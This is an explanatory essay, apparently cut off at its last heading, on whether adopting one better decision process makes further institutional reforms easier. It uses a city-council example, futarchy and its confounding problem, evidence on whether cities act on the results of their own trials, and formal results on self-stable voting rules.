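# Reform cascades and institutional lock-in: does adopting one better decision process make further reforms easier?

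## The question and the ideas it rests on

A reform cascade is a series of reforms in which each one makes the next more likely. The idea is especially appealing when the first reform changes how a government or company makes decisions. An organization that decides better should also decide better about its own rules, so one improvement might lead to another. But reform might also stop there, because the organization may grow comfortable with its new procedure and the people who run it may come to resist further change.

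Suppose a city council of nine members chooses every spring among proposals for the coming year, such as a bus lane, a branch library or a parking levy. For decades the members have listened to whoever came to the hearing, bargained for a week and voted. This year they adopt a better process. An independent panel writes a short forecast of what each proposal will cost and what it will do, the city publishes the forecasts before the vote, and two years later the panel checks how accurate they were. If the council then wastes less money and builds more of what residents use, is it more likely to reform itself again, less likely, or neither?

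Each answer is plausible. Members who have seen the forecasts help may want to test their other habits in the same way, or they may feel that they have already reformed and the subject is closed. The next reform may also depend on something the panel doesn't affect, such as who wins the next election. Distinguishing these possibilities requires some vocabulary, and the same word often has more than one meaning because several disciplines have worked on parts of the problem.

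### Rules, paths and barriers

An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles that shapes what people in a group may do and how the group decides. The council is an institution, and the panel will become one if it survives. A decision process is the procedure by which a body turns information and preferences into a choice. The council holds a hearing, bargains and takes a majority vote, and it now has a forecast to consult. The panel is the "first reform", the improved decision process whose adoption is supposed to make later reforms easier.

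A meta-rule is a rule for choosing or changing other rules. For example, a city may let a simple majority of its council rewrite the council's standing orders but require a referendum to change the city charter. Both requirements are meta-rules. The term comes from the economist Paul Romer's blog post *Meta-Rules*. The philosopher Jacob Barrett, whose article is the fullest philosophical treatment of the subject, prefers "secondary rules", and the economist Robin Hanson, in *Meta Institutions*, writes about institutions that structure our choice of institutions.

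Path dependence means that later outcomes depend on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions. Suppose the council sets up its panel a year before a budget crisis. By the time the crisis comes, the panel has a record and some supporters, and it survives the cuts. If the crisis had come first, nobody would have voted to fund a panel.

Scholars disagree about how much the term "path dependence" should cover. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, distinguished a broad usage, in which earlier events affect later ones in any way, from a narrow one, in which each step down a path makes further steps down the same path more likely. He chose the narrow usage for clarity. The question about the council also needs the broad one, because a first reform may matter because it provokes a reaction in the opposite direction. Page (2006), in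 *Path Dependence*, complained that many supposed cases depend only on which events have happened, not on their order.

Page also distinguished history that affects the next outcome from history that affects where things settle in the long run. His example is Early Stuart England, where eligible men took turns in elected office. Who held a seat in any one period depended on who had held it before, but over time each man held it about as often as the others. Similarly, a first reform could change only the timing of later ones. The panel might bring the council's next reform forward by five years without leading to any reform that the city would not have reached anyway.

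Entrenchment is any process, deliberate or not, that makes an institution harder to change. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) distinguishes formal from functional entrenchment. The council could entrench its panel formally by writing it into the city charter. The panel would be functionally entrenched if a simple majority could still repeal it but, some years on, its staff, the firms that sell it data and the neighbourhood groups whose proposals score well all came to the budget hearing to defend it. Functional entrenchment can make an institution just as hard to remove. Levinson and Sachs give the example of Social Security, the American public pension programme, which no special legal barrier protects from repeal. They find it odd that courts and legal scholars condemn most formal entrenchment outside constitutions, on the principle that a present majority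 may not bind later ones, yet give so little attention to the functional kind.

In *Entrenchment*, the sociologist Paul Starr (2019) treats much of politics as a struggle to make changes that opponents will find hard to undo. He told his interviewer, DiMaggio, in *Democracy's Long Game* that he uses the term "entrenchment" neutrally, despite its negative sound, to cover the rule of law as well as inherited privilege. Something entrenched is hard to reverse but not necessarily permanent.

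Entrenchment can end in lock-in, a state in which an institution stays even though nobody would choose it afresh, because leaving it would take too much money or effort or because something blocks the way. The council would have locked itself in if, in fifteen years, a cheaper method forecast better than the panel and the council kept the panel only because scrapping it would take a referendum that no one would fund. If each new council reviews the panel and would willingly set it up again, there is no lock-in, however old the panel gets.

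Other writers define lock-in differently. Barrett (2020), in *Social Reform in a Complex World*, uses the term for a change that prevents further changes, often because it creates interest groups able to defend the new status quo. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research organisation concerned with the long-term future, points out that defining lock-in as a state nobody can leave excludes rulers who could change course at any time but never will. The essay instead treats lock-in as a large amount of predictable path dependence, with no sharp boundary. The narrower meaning is more useful for the council, because it distinguishes a panel that lasts on its merits from one that lasts because nobody can remove it.

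Backlash is opposition provoked by a reform that reverses the reform or blocks later ones. For example, developers whose projects received bad forecasts might fund candidates who promise to abolish the panel and anything like it. Barrett's historical examples are the American prohibition of alcohol and the Fugitive Slave Act.

Two institutions are complementary when each works better with the other present. The panel forecasts better if city departments publish their spending records, and the records do more good once there is a panel to read them. Complementarity makes the second reform more valuable but not necessarily more likely, since someone still has to propose it and win the vote. It therefore doesn't imply a cascade by itself. Barrett distinguishes two kinds of complexity, one in how institutions combine to produce results and the other in how one change helps or hinders later changes.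 He adds that two reforms that would each do good alone may do harm together.

### Lasting, spreading and excluding

When people say that a reform has "taken hold", they may mean that it has lasted, that it has led to other reforms, or that it has blocked the alternatives. These claims are easy to confuse because a single success story often contains all three. The council example shows that each can be true while the others are false.

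A reform can be good and last for decades without starting a cascade. For example, a council's forecasting panel might still write its forecasts every spring after thirty years. Over that time, the council might have taken up some ideas for changing its procedures and dropped others, with no involvement from the panel, and made changes about as often as it would have without one.

Now suppose the panel is short-lived. In its second year, it notices that the council keeps approving projects without money to maintain them, so it recommends a five-year budget and a public register of each project's final cost. The council adopts both. A new majority then abolishes the panel to save on salaries but keeps the budget and the register, and council members later change how they award contracts because of the costs recorded in the register. The panel led to further reforms that outlasted it. It also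 closed off no options, since the new majority can still set up another panel or something quite different.

Exclusion without the rest is the least intuitive case. Residents have campaigned for years for a citizens' assembly, whose members the city would pick by lot, but the council sets up the panel instead. The panel forecasts badly, closes after three years and leads to no other reform. By then the campaign has broken up, and councillors answer every new idea about procedure by saying that they tried that sort of thing once. The city no longer has the panel, and the assembly is no longer an option.

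The claims can also combine in misleading ways. A council might adopt ten further reforms, all built around the panel's forecasts, and for that reason never again consider doing without the panel. Someone counting reforms would correctly see a cascade but could miss that the council had become less able to switch to a different kind of process.

Keeping the claims apart also shows how much a given theory explains. Pierson's narrow sense of path dependence rests on increasing returns, in which the benefits of staying on a path grow relative to the alternatives. That is mainly a reason to expect a reform to last, and a lasting reform need not lead to anything new. Page argues that path dependence often comes from exclusion instead. When money, space or time is limited, choosing one thing rules out another, so history matters even if the chosen thing never improves with use. For example, a council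 that can afford only one advisory body rules out the alternatives as soon as it picks a panel.

None of this settles whether it is bad for an institution to last or to exclude alternatives. Barrett, who strongly values openness to change, still wants institutions that solve real problems to stay stable for as long as they solve them. Stability becomes a problem when an institution stops solving them and the barrier to change remains.

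### Reforming a policy and reforming the way of deciding

A reform can change a policy, such as a tax, or the process for choosing policies, such as how taxes are set. Hanson, in *Policy vs. Meta-Policy*, calls the second kind "meta-policy" and thinks people neglect it. His evidence is a survey by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, which asked 51 scholars and commentators what one or two changes they would make, given a magic wand, to improve America's long-term growth. By Hanson's count, only seven of the answers, including his own, leaned towards changing how the country chooses its policies.

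The distinction between policies and decision processes matters for cascades because only a decision process could, even in principle, improve how its own successors are chosen. A parking levy can affect later reforms by raising money that could pay for them and by creating supporters and opponents. Levinson and Sachs describe a much stronger effect of this sort in Wisconsin, where a Republican-dominated legislature rewrote labour law in 2011 in a way that weakened public-sector unions, which generally support Democratic candidates. A policy can change who wins the next political contest, but it doesn't give anyone a better way to judge whether the next proposal is good.

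The panel could make later reforms better, because its forecasts bear on whatever the council considers next, including changes to the council's own procedure, such as a longer budget cycle or a new way of appointing the panel. If the forecasts help members choose well among such proposals, the first reform has improved the ones that follow. This requires the council to send questions of procedure to the panel, and many councils would send it only questions about matters like bus lanes. It also requires that skill at forecasting the effects of bus lanes carry over to forecasting the effects of rules. The panel may also be biased towards panels. Hanson, in *Meta Institutions*, lists among his basic questions which institutions are biased towards others like themselves.

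A case from the United States Congress shows how the two kinds of reform fit together. As Romer tells it, members of Congress used to be able to amend bills to forbid closing a particular military base. Few wanted to lose jobs in their own districts, so obsolete bases stayed open, although there was wide agreement that the rule was bad. Congress then changed the way it voted. An independent commission now reviews the closures that the Department of Defense proposes and sends its recommendations to the President. If the President approves, the closures go ahead unless Congress votes the list down. The President and Congress must each accept or reject the entire list. Romer counts five successful rounds of closures since 1988.

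Those closures are policies. The better process led to better policy, which is the usual reason for wanting a better process. To count as a cascade, the reform would also have had to lead Congress to change how it decides other things, and Romer does not suggest that it did.

It is not always obvious which of the two kinds a reform belongs to. Among the process reforms in the Cato survey, Hanson included larger budgets for the federal statistical agencies and for congressional staff, which on paper are spending measures. He counted them because the money would go into the information and expertise the government uses to make its choices. It seems right to classify a measure by what it acts on, whatever its legal form.

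### Who has raised the question

Research on this question is spread across several fields. Economists who write about reform tend to ask why bad rules survive when most people would gain from dropping them. Romer's answer is that meta-rules can be bad enough to prevent a vote on the meta-rules themselves, trapping reasonable people who follow the rules. *Book Review* (Saint-Paul, 2022), an essay on Starr's book, describes policies that persist because they benefit some interest group, until the strain between entrenched custom and the need for change ends in a crisis. Political scientists such as Pierson and Page have done the most to explain persistence, but their work helps explain why the panel would last more than whether it would lead to other reforms.

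Philosophers of social reform ask what reformers should aim for. Barrett suggests that reformers consider not only the good a reform does now but also whether it makes a society's arrangements more "progressive", meaning more conducive to further improvement in general. Hanson hopes that betting markets advising on the choice of institutions would have a similar effect.

Writers on the long-term future have taken up the question most recently. Institutions have so far changed partly because the people who ran them died and their successors wanted different things. Forethought argues that AI systems able to enforce a constitution could remove that source of change, perhaps indefinitely. If so, much would depend on which institutions are in place when AI becomes that capable, and on whether adopting one better decision process leads to others before then.

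## The argument that one better decision process brings others

Hanson gives one of the boldest reasons to expect a cascade. He argues that institutions strongly shape history and that people change them at definite moments, often after watching a cheap test somewhere else. But before anyone runs the test, somebody has to make the case for it, and who gets a hearing depends largely on universities, journals, grant panels, newspapers and think tanks. Hanson calls these "meta-institutions" and thinks they work badly. By his account, prestigious intellectuals have spent a few centuries escaping outside checks, first by replacing prizes with grants and then by introducing tenure and peer review, and academics now work mainly to impress one another. Better meta-institutions would let people learn faster about most subjects, including how to design institutions.

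Barrett reaches a similar conclusion without the complaint about academics. He describes a democracy that treats its reforms as experiments. Citizens and their representatives vote to try a reform, monitor the results and vote again on whether to keep it. They can test their voting and monitoring procedures the same way, so the system can get better at improving itself.

Set out in steps, the argument has four premises:

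1. The new process gives more accurate judgements of proposals than the old one did.
2. The organization uses the process to judge the design of institutions, including the process itself.
3. People act on its verdicts.
4. Each reform adopted in this way keeps up or raises the organization's capacity for the next.

If all four premises hold, the council's forecasting panel should lead to a second reform, and the second to a third. But any of them can fail while the others hold. The panel might forecast well but never receive a proposal about procedure, or it might recommend a better budget process that members don't adopt. The fourth premise also has a weaker and a stronger version. If capacity only holds steady, reforms continue at about the same rate. They speed up only if capacity grows.

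### More accurate judgements

Futarchy is the most detailed proposal for a better decision process. In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, Hanson (2013) suggested that voters choose the government's goals and that speculators' bets determine its policies. Elected representatives would oversee the measurement of national welfare afterwards, so that the bets could pay out.

Suppose the council wants to know whether a bus lane would raise an index of residents' welfare. It opens two betting markets on the index's value in five years. Bets in the first market stand only if the council builds the lane, and bets in the second stand only if it doesn't. The organizer refunds the bets that don't apply. If the index trades clearly higher in the first market, the council builds the lane. People who know something useful have a reason to bet, because they make money if they are right. Hanson's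 introductory page, *Futarchy*, reports that betting markets consistently beat Hewlett Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales.

Forecasting printer sales is easier in one important respect than judging a policy, because nobody has to work out what would have happened otherwise. The blogger Dynomight uses conditional probabilities to explain the difficulty in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. If P(A|B) = 0.9, someone who observes B should expect A with 90 per cent confidence. But the figure doesn't measure the chance of A if someone deliberately brings B about. Dynomight had earlier compared conditional markets to observational studies, which have the same weakness, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, an early forum post, gave an example in which a society governed by futarchy makes the wrong decision for this reason.

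An invented example shows how large the error can be. In a good year for the city's finances, the welfare index will reach 100 without the bus lane and 98 with it. In a bad year it will reach 60 without the lane and 58 with it. Good and bad years are equally likely. The lane lowers the index by 2 points either way, so the council should reject it. But council members see the finance department's figures before they vote, and traders don't. Members approve 80 per cent of such projects in good years and 20 per cent in bad ones, so approval is a sign of a good year. Traders who know these rates will correctly price the index at 90 if the lane goes ahead (0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 58) and at 68 if it doesn't (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60). These prices make the lane appear to raise the index by 22 points.

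Hanson has discussed this problem since 1999. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he explains that it can arise when new information comes out after trading has set the prices and then influences the decision. The bias therefore appears only when people decide on the basis of something the prices don't reflect. He first suggests letting the market make the decision directly or letting the decision-makers trade on what they know, and measuring prices over a short, announced period. If the finance department published its figures before trading began, traders in a good year would compare 98 with 100 and get the right answer.

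As a further safeguard, *Decision Selection Bias* proposes randomly rejecting about 5 per cent of the changes that the system would otherwise have accepted. He argues that randomly dropping a change the organization wanted does much less harm than randomly making one it didn't want. In the bus-lane example, the randomly rejected lanes come from the same mix of years as the approved ones, so the index averages 92 after a random rejection and 90 after an approval, correctly showing that approval causes a loss of 2 points.

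The safeguard works here only if traders can bet on random rejections separately. If random rejections were pooled with ordinary ones, they would move the "no lane" price only from 68 to about 69. A reader of Hanson's post asked about this, and Hanson's older dice-based scheme used only prices conditional on the random draw. Hanson accepts that estimates of what happens after adoption may still be biased, and wants to run laboratory experiments to find robust rules.

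This fix seems workable for bus lanes but is much less helpful for institutions. A city can give up one bus lane in twenty, but it may rewrite its charter only once in a generation. Randomly vetoing the new charter would infuriate the people who had campaigned for it, and traders would wait decades to learn anything from the result.

Barrett gives a more general reason for doubt. Following the philosopher Gerald Gaus, he points out that an error in predicting how one institution will work carries over into predictions about every institution connected to it. Forecasts therefore get worse as changes get bigger and as the forecasts reach further into the future. The cascade argument depends on good judgement about large changes with distant effects, which even an improved process is worst at predicting.

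Hanson thinks futarchy is most valuable for a few large and radical changes, but he expects people to learn to run it by using it for decisions such as hiring and project deadlines, where similar cases come up often and the results arrive quickly.

### Applying the process to institutions

Hanson's full design for futarchy would leave some rules of government to the legislature, which would still pass laws on how to measure welfare, on its own procedures and on how its members win their seats. He told the podcast Clearer Thinking that he would change how democracy gathers information but not how it settles values. The welfare measure needs this protection because, if traders' bets could alter it, it could no longer settle the bets on terms that voters had agreed to. But the exception covers several of the rules that would matter most in a cascade, so even the full design would meet the second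 premise only in part.

Barrett makes no such exception. He wants reformers to ask how much any change adds to a society's progressiveness, meaning how likely its institutions are to keep improving and how fast. But he also argues against "ideal theory", the approach of first identifying the most just possible society and then working towards it. He says nobody can do this, because nobody can predict how such a different society would work or which steps would lead there. One could object that, for the same reasons, nobody can identify the most progressive set of institutions or the steps towards it.

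Barrett replies that reformers don't need a picture of the perfect institution. They can look for present obstacles to improvement and remove them. One of his examples is that politicians have an incentive to oversell a reform to get it passed, and then to prevent anyone from monitoring it, because it probably won't deliver what they promised. A council could deal with that by requiring whoever proposes a reform to state in advance which figures residents should judge it by.

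He admits that a series of such steps could still lead away from the best arrangement. But he argues that the danger is smaller than it is for someone pursuing ideal justice, because removing obstacles to improvement generally adds to people's understanding and to their ability to make further changes. He claims only that his approach is better than the alternatives, not that it is guaranteed to succeed.

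The reply answers the charge that Barrett asks for impossible knowledge. It gives less support to a cascade, because the argument for one depends mostly on the word "generally". A change that makes the next reform easier is progressive by definition, but whether it also helps the reform after that depends on how people respond, which Barrett thinks is very hard to predict.

Even an organization that reviews its own procedures may do so with a process that favours keeping that same process. The next section covers the formal literature on whether a voting rule would survive a vote held under that rule.

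### Acting on the verdicts

Some of the best evidence on whether governments act on what they learn comes from American cities that tested changes to their letters and emails. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomized trials that 30 cities ran from 2015 to 2019 with a national "nudge unit", a team that applies behavioural science to public services. In one trial, a city sent some people its usual letter about an unpaid traffic fine and others a simpler version, then compared how many in each group paid within three months. Starting in 2021, the researchers asked each of the 67 departments involved whether it had since used any of the versions it had tested.

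The cities had few good excuses for ignoring the results. The changes were cheap, city staff had helped design them, and the departments had dealt with legal and political objections before the trials began. DellaVigna and colleagues report that staff correctly recalled the findings years later in 14 of the 15 cases the researchers could check.

Even so, the cities adopted only 20 of the 73 tested changes (27 per cent). How well a change had worked made little difference. According to the policy brief by DellaVigna and colleagues, cities adopted 4 of the 16 changes that had shown no benefit, 6 of the 24 with a positive but statistically insignificant effect, and 10 of the 33 with a positive and significant one. The main predictor of adoption was whether the city had already been sending a similar letter or email. Cities adopted 14 of the 21 changes to existing letters or emails, but only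 6 of the 52 that required a new one. That gap was 55 percentage points, while the researchers and nudge-unit staff who made predictions had expected 11 on average.

DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to organizational inertia. An existing letter already has staff and a schedule, so changing the wording is easy, whereas a new letter stops when the trial ends unless someone arranges to keep sending it. The cost of paper and postage doesn't explain the gap, because the gap was similar for online messages. Differences between well-run and badly run cities don't explain it either, because it also appeared between departments of the same city. When surveyed about what would help, city employees ranked priority from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom. The researchers estimate that the cities got about a third of the improvement they would have had from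 adopting every effective change.

A sceptic about cascades can reasonably argue that if a city won't act on its own findings about a letter, it is unlikely to act on findings about its charter. But letters differ greatly from constitutional rules. Nobody assigned the cities at random to revise an old letter or write a new one either, so some unmeasured difference could explain part of the gap. If inertia is the explanation, the results also give optimists some support, because cities adopted recommendations two thirds of the time when these fitted into an existing routine. A first reform might therefore help later ones more by giving recommendations a regular route to a decision than by making them more accurate. The commission on military bases had such a route, since its approved lists took effect unless Congress voted them down.

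A reform can also fall short after it is adopted. *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (2025) treats choosing a policy and extending it to full scale as separate stages, and cites evidence that administrative friction can reduce a policy's benefits as it is scaled up.

Futarchy would deal with inaction by making the market's result binding, but someone in authority would first have to agree to that. In *Futarchy Futurism*, Hanson expects the most resistance from powerful managers who take pride in making decisions themselves. He thinks funding is a promising place to start because bosses have never fully controlled their own funding.

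### Capacity for the next reform

Reich (2016), in *Incomplete Designs*, looked at what happens after someone orders an institutional reform. A new process usually leaves other people to fill in the details, set up the supporting offices and apply the rules to particular cases. They may do this no better than they made the decisions that prompted the reform. Reich's examples include the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, which gives procedural rights to arrested foreigners because governments tend to favour their own people. In the United States, much of the job of carrying it out falls to state and local governments, which bear the costs, see little benefit and have repeatedly failed to make the necessary changes.

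The council would face the same difficulty, because somebody has to choose the panel's members, decide which proposals need a forecast and pick the figures that will show whether a forecast was right. In practice the same nine people would do this, and they could bargain over seats on the panel as they used to bargain over bus lanes. Futarchy has a similar problem. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes several ways a proposer could raise the price that favours their proposal without creating matching value, and argues that a robust system needs human reviewers. Somebody then has to choose the reviewers and keep them honest.

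At worst, a body needs the quality it lacks in order to build the institution that would supply it. Reich calls a reform a "leverage design" if the people carrying it out need less of the quality than it will provide, and an "echo design" if they need more. The forecasting panel is probably a leverage design, because councillors who can't forecast can still recognize someone with a good forecasting record. A constitutional convention is an echo design, because its delegates must be unusually fair and representative before their society has the rules that would produce fair representation.

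Reich says in a footnote that the leverage design he discusses makes similar acts of design easier in future, while a convention does not. If he is right, a cascade is more likely to consist of reforms that supply information than of reforms that need people to act against their own interests. The panel might well lead to better budgeting, but it is much less likely to lead incumbent councillors to redraw their own districts fairly.

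Reich describes his conclusion as cautious optimism. A designer can give the remaining decisions to a more suitable body, limit the body that already has them, or write a rule so definite that it leaves little to decide. He suggests that reforms of the American tax agency worked better when they came from Congress or the White House than when the agency had to change itself. Each remedy has a drawback, however. Someone has to supervise the body whose decisions are limited, and definite rules can't be adapted to unusual cases.

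Reforms can also conflict even when people carry them out well. Barrett warns that two good reforms may do harm together, an example of what he calls "combinatorial complexity". He supports this with a theorem by the economists Lipsey and Lancaster, which shows that if a market fails to meet two of the conditions for an efficient outcome, correcting one failure may leave people worse off. A panel that judges proposals one at a time could easily miss such conflicts.

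A good reform can also make the next one harder to pass, which is part of what he calls "transitional complexity". If a country opened its borders first, for example, that might reduce public support for generous welfare programmes it proposed later.

To address these problems, Barrett wants institutions with learning mechanisms, which gather and store evidence about past reforms, and selection mechanisms, which keep the successful reforms and remove the failures. He doesn't expect better forecasting to solve the problems. Some of the writers he discusses would do this selection and learning mainly through central democratic decisions, while others would let many jurisdictions try different rules at once and copy what works. If selection works, the fourth premise can be weaker, because it can allow for some reforms that reduce the capacity for further change, provided that people notice and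 can still reverse them.

### How long a run would last

The premises can hold to different degrees, and a simple model shows how they combine. Its numbers are an illustration and not an estimate. Let r be the average number of further reforms that each reform prompts, counting only those that would not have happened anyway. The first reform prompts r others on average, those prompt r² between them, and so on. When r is below 1, the expected total, including the first reform, is

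1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

Suppose each reform leads people to make four new proposals. People using the process judge half of them worthwhile, and the organization enacts a quarter of those. Then r = 4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5, and the expected total is 2 reforms, the first and, on average, just one more that it brings about.

If the organization doubles its enactment rate to a half, r rises to 1, and each round produces as many reforms on average as the one before. Chance will still end every run eventually, but a few last so long that the average total is infinite. The expected total rises steeply as r approaches 1, from 4 when r is 0.75 to 10 when r is 0.9. Two organizations that look similar could therefore have very different histories of reform.

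The adoption rates for city letters show how much enactment matters, although they are not estimates for institutional reform. If half of the proposals are worthwhile, the 12 per cent rate for new letters would make r about 0.24 and the total about 1.3. The 67 per cent rate for existing letters would put r above 1.

More accurate judgement, however, may not lengthen the run of reforms. Suppose a better panel finds that only one proposal in four is worthwhile, where the council used to think two were. If a quarter of the proposals judged worthwhile are still enacted, r falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the council makes fewer reforms, though presumably better ones.

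The formula also assumes that r stays the same from round to round, which the fourth premise is supposed to guarantee. If r begins at 1 but halves with every round, perhaps because supporters tire or each reform creates new opponents, the expected total is only about 2.6.

### Gradual spread

Hanson has promoted futarchy for 25 years, but organizations have only recently begun to try it in earnest. In *Futarchy Futurism*, he expects it to spread mostly gradually, from one industry, type of organization or kind of decision to another, and doesn't forecast a sudden run of reforms. People tend not to believe that something new will work for them until they see it work in a case much like their own. Each new area also needs its own practical details, which people have to find by experiment. If few such details turn out to be needed, he says, adoption could be faster and jump between more distant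 areas.

He expects the first users to be organizations that have owners firmly in control and a simple measure of success that everyone accepts, such as a share price. Privately held companies meet the first condition, and publicly traded companies meet the second. Governments and charities might have more to gain, because pride and politics distort more of their decisions, but they find it harder to agree on a measure. People may also oppose futarchy simply because their political opponents support it.

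In this forecast, one adoption raises the chance of another, but mainly in neighbouring organizations. That could produce a long run of adoptions even if r inside each organization stayed well below 1, though they would all be adoptions of the same reform. A thousand companies could use betting markets to set project deadlines without any of them changing how it chooses its board.

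## Whether a decision rule would vote to replace itself

The cascade argument applies only to organizations that use their decision process to change their own rules. Suppose the nine council members vote on their own voting rule. A proposal currently passes with five votes, and someone moves to raise the threshold to six. The members vote on this motion under the existing rule, so it needs only five votes. If it passes, a later motion to return to five will need six.

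The economists Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, asked which voting rules would survive votes held under those same rules on whether to replace them. Their results are mainly about which rules last, not which are best, but they also show when one change of rule allows or prevents another.

### Why voters care about the rule

In their model, n voters choose between the status quo and a change. The voting rule is a number s, and the change goes ahead if at least s voters support it. With nine voters, s = 5 is simple majority, s = 9 is unanimity, and s = 1 lets any single voter impose a change.

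The voters choose the rule before they know what the proposal will be. Each voter i knows only the probability pᵢ of favouring the change when it comes, along with everyone else's probability, and the voters' opinions are independent of one another. A voter gets 1 if the decision goes the way he or she wants and 0 otherwise. The expected payoff from rule s is therefore

Uᵢ(s) = pᵢ × Pr(at least s − 1 others favour the change) + (1 − pᵢ) × Pr(at most s − 1 others favour it)

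The first term covers cases where the voter wants the change and gets it, and the second covers cases where the voter wants the status quo and keeps it.

Voters who usually want change generally prefer a low threshold and cautious voters a high one, but a voter's ideal threshold depends on how they compare with the others. Barberà and Jackson give an example with ten voters, four of whom will favour the change with probability 1 per cent and six with probability 99 per cent. If exactly three people favour the change, they almost certainly all come from the group of six. Each member of that group then has just under a one in two chance of being among the three, and so would rather the three lost. If exactly four people favour the change, that chance rises to nearly two thirds, and each member would rather the four won. The ideal rule for the six therefore requires 4 votes. By the same reasoning,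 the ideal rule for the four cautious voters requires 8.

If all the voters have the same probability of supporting a change, they all want simple majority, even if that probability is only 1 per cent. However the vote splits, each voter is more likely to be on the larger side, so each wants the larger side to win.

Badger proved in 1972 that every voter in every such group has an ideal threshold (or occasionally two adjacent ones that tie) and likes other thresholds less the further they are from it in either direction. Barberà and Jackson added that a voter more inclined to support change never has a higher ideal threshold than one less inclined.

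### The council's vote on its own threshold

A rule s, which requires s votes to pass a change, is self-stable if, for every other rule s′, fewer than s voters strictly prefer s′ to s. No other rule can then win enough votes to replace it.

Suppose the nine council members' ideal thresholds are 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 and 8, and that each member prefers a threshold nearer to their own ideal. These ideals are assumed rather than derived from probabilities. The council starts with a 5-vote rule. A motion to raise the threshold to 6 passes with seven votes, from everyone except the two members whose ideal is 5. A motion to raise it to 7 instead also passes, but with only five votes, because the two members whose ideal is 6 are indifferent between 5 and 7 and don't vote for the change.

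Suppose the motion for 6 came first. Five members would still prefer 7, but they need six votes, so the council stays at 6. If the motion for 7 had come first, the council would have stayed at 7, because only four members would prefer 6 and they would need seven votes.

| Rule in force | Best-supported challenger | Votes for the challenger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 7 | The rule changes |
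| 6 | 7 | 5 | The rule stays |
| 7 | 6 | 4 | The rule stays |
| 8 | 7 | 7 | The rule stays |
| 9 | 8 | 9 | The rule changes |

So thresholds of 6, 7 and 8 are all self-stable, and the council could end up with any of them, since a motion to go straight from 5 to 8 would also get five votes. At 8, it would be stuck with a threshold that seven of the nine members want to lower. This is path dependence in Page's strict sense, because the members, their preferences and the available motions are the same and only the order of the motions differs.

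It also gives a lot of power to whoever makes the first motion. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) studies a related problem, in which one person makes a series of proposals and fits each to what the group has already accepted. Under a condition that many collective choices satisfy, that person can get dictatorial power, and majority rule may be a poor safeguard. The council therefore has reason to ask who decides which reforms the forecasting panel examines and in what order, because that person may influence the outcome more than the forecasts do.

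When the council raised its threshold from 5 to 6, it made the next reform of its decision process harder. In general, when a rule governs its own amendment, raising the threshold makes later rule changes harder and lowering it makes them easier. A cascade in voting rules is therefore more likely to begin with a reform that makes decisions easier than with one that makes them more careful.

### When a self-stable rule exists

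Barberà and Jackson prove several results about which groups have such a rule:

- If every voter has the same probability of favouring change and n is odd, simple majority is the only self-stable rule. If n is even, there are two, n/2 and n/2 + 1.
- If the voters fall into two types, at least one self-stable rule exists, but it may not be simple majority. In the group of ten, the self-stable rules are 7 and 8.
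- If the median of the voters' ideal thresholds is at or above simple majority, that median is self-stable.
- If the voters fall into three or more types, there may be no self-stable rule at all.

The first result depends on all voters being alike. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) omits this condition when it summarizes the theorem, which makes simple majority sound far more secure than it is.

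Barberà and Jackson give a five-voter example of the last case. Three voters favour change with probability 1/2, one with probability 3/8 and one with probability 3/16, so their ideal thresholds are 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4. Everyone wants to raise the threshold from 1 and lower it from 5. At 4, the first four voters have enough votes to lower it to 3. At 3, the first three can lower it to 2. But at 2, the last two can raise it to 3, so the group can alternate between 2 and 3 forever.

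The group makes no progress here, even though a simple count would make this a long reform cascade, with each rule change creating the conditions for the next to pass. A long run of reforms is not evidence of improvement unless something other than the run itself shows that the later rules are better.

A group with no self-stable rule still has none if its probabilities change slightly, so such groups are not isolated exceptions. They are a minority, however, because the mirror image of each one, in which every probability p becomes 1 − p, always has a self-stable rule. If a group forbids thresholds below simple majority, some rule is always self-stable among those that remain.

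Self-stability is a fairly weak test, because a challenger must win s votes while the existing rule needs none. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* describes a harder test, set by Koray, which a rule passes only if it would choose itself over the alternatives whatever the voters' preferences. When there are at least three alternatives, dictatorship is the only rule that passes this test, respects unanimous wishes and gives no alternative a built-in advantage. Ordinary voting thresholds escape this result because they favor the status quo. A rule that has survived many attempts to change it may therefore owe its survival more to this advantage than to its merits.

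### A separate rule for amendments

Most constitutions set a separate voting threshold for changing the ordinary voting rule. Barberà and Jackson represent such a constitution as a pair (s, S), where s is the number of votes needed for ordinary business and S the number needed to change s. The constitution is self-stable if, for every alternative s′, fewer than S voters prefer s′ to s.

If the thresholds for ordinary business and amendments can differ, two kinds of constitution are self-stable for every group. The first uses simple majority for ordinary business and unanimity for amendments. When the group has an odd number of members, it also works with an amendment threshold of all but one member. The second uses the median of the members' ideal thresholds for ordinary business, and simple majority or any higher threshold for amendments. No other combination is self-stable for every group.

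An arrangement that requires a simple majority for laws and two thirds for amendments can therefore fail. Suppose that in a group of 16, 5 voters each have a 1 per cent chance of favouring change and the other 11 each have a 99 per cent chance. A simple majority is 9 votes. All 11 would like a lower threshold, and they have just enough votes to reach two thirds and amend the rule. The arrangement holds only if more than a third of the voters don't want to raise the simple-majority threshold and more than a third don't want to lower it.

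Setting the amendment threshold below the ordinary one causes more obvious trouble. Until 2000, Californian school bonds needed two thirds of the vote, but a ballot measure could change that requirement with a simple majority. Proposition 39 lowered the requirement to 55 per cent that year. Barberà and Jackson note that the measure passed with 53.4 per cent, too little to approve a school bond under either the old rule or the new one.

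Requiring unanimity for amendments protects simple majority by blocking any change of threshold that even one voter dislikes, but this would also stop most cascades at the first step. It may even block changes that would leave everyone better off. *Why Efficient Reforms Fail* (2026) presents a model in which this happens because people care about each other's gains and losses. A council member might veto a reform that would help him because it would also help a rival. In that model, majority voting may allow the reform to pass.

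### Refusing the first step because of the second

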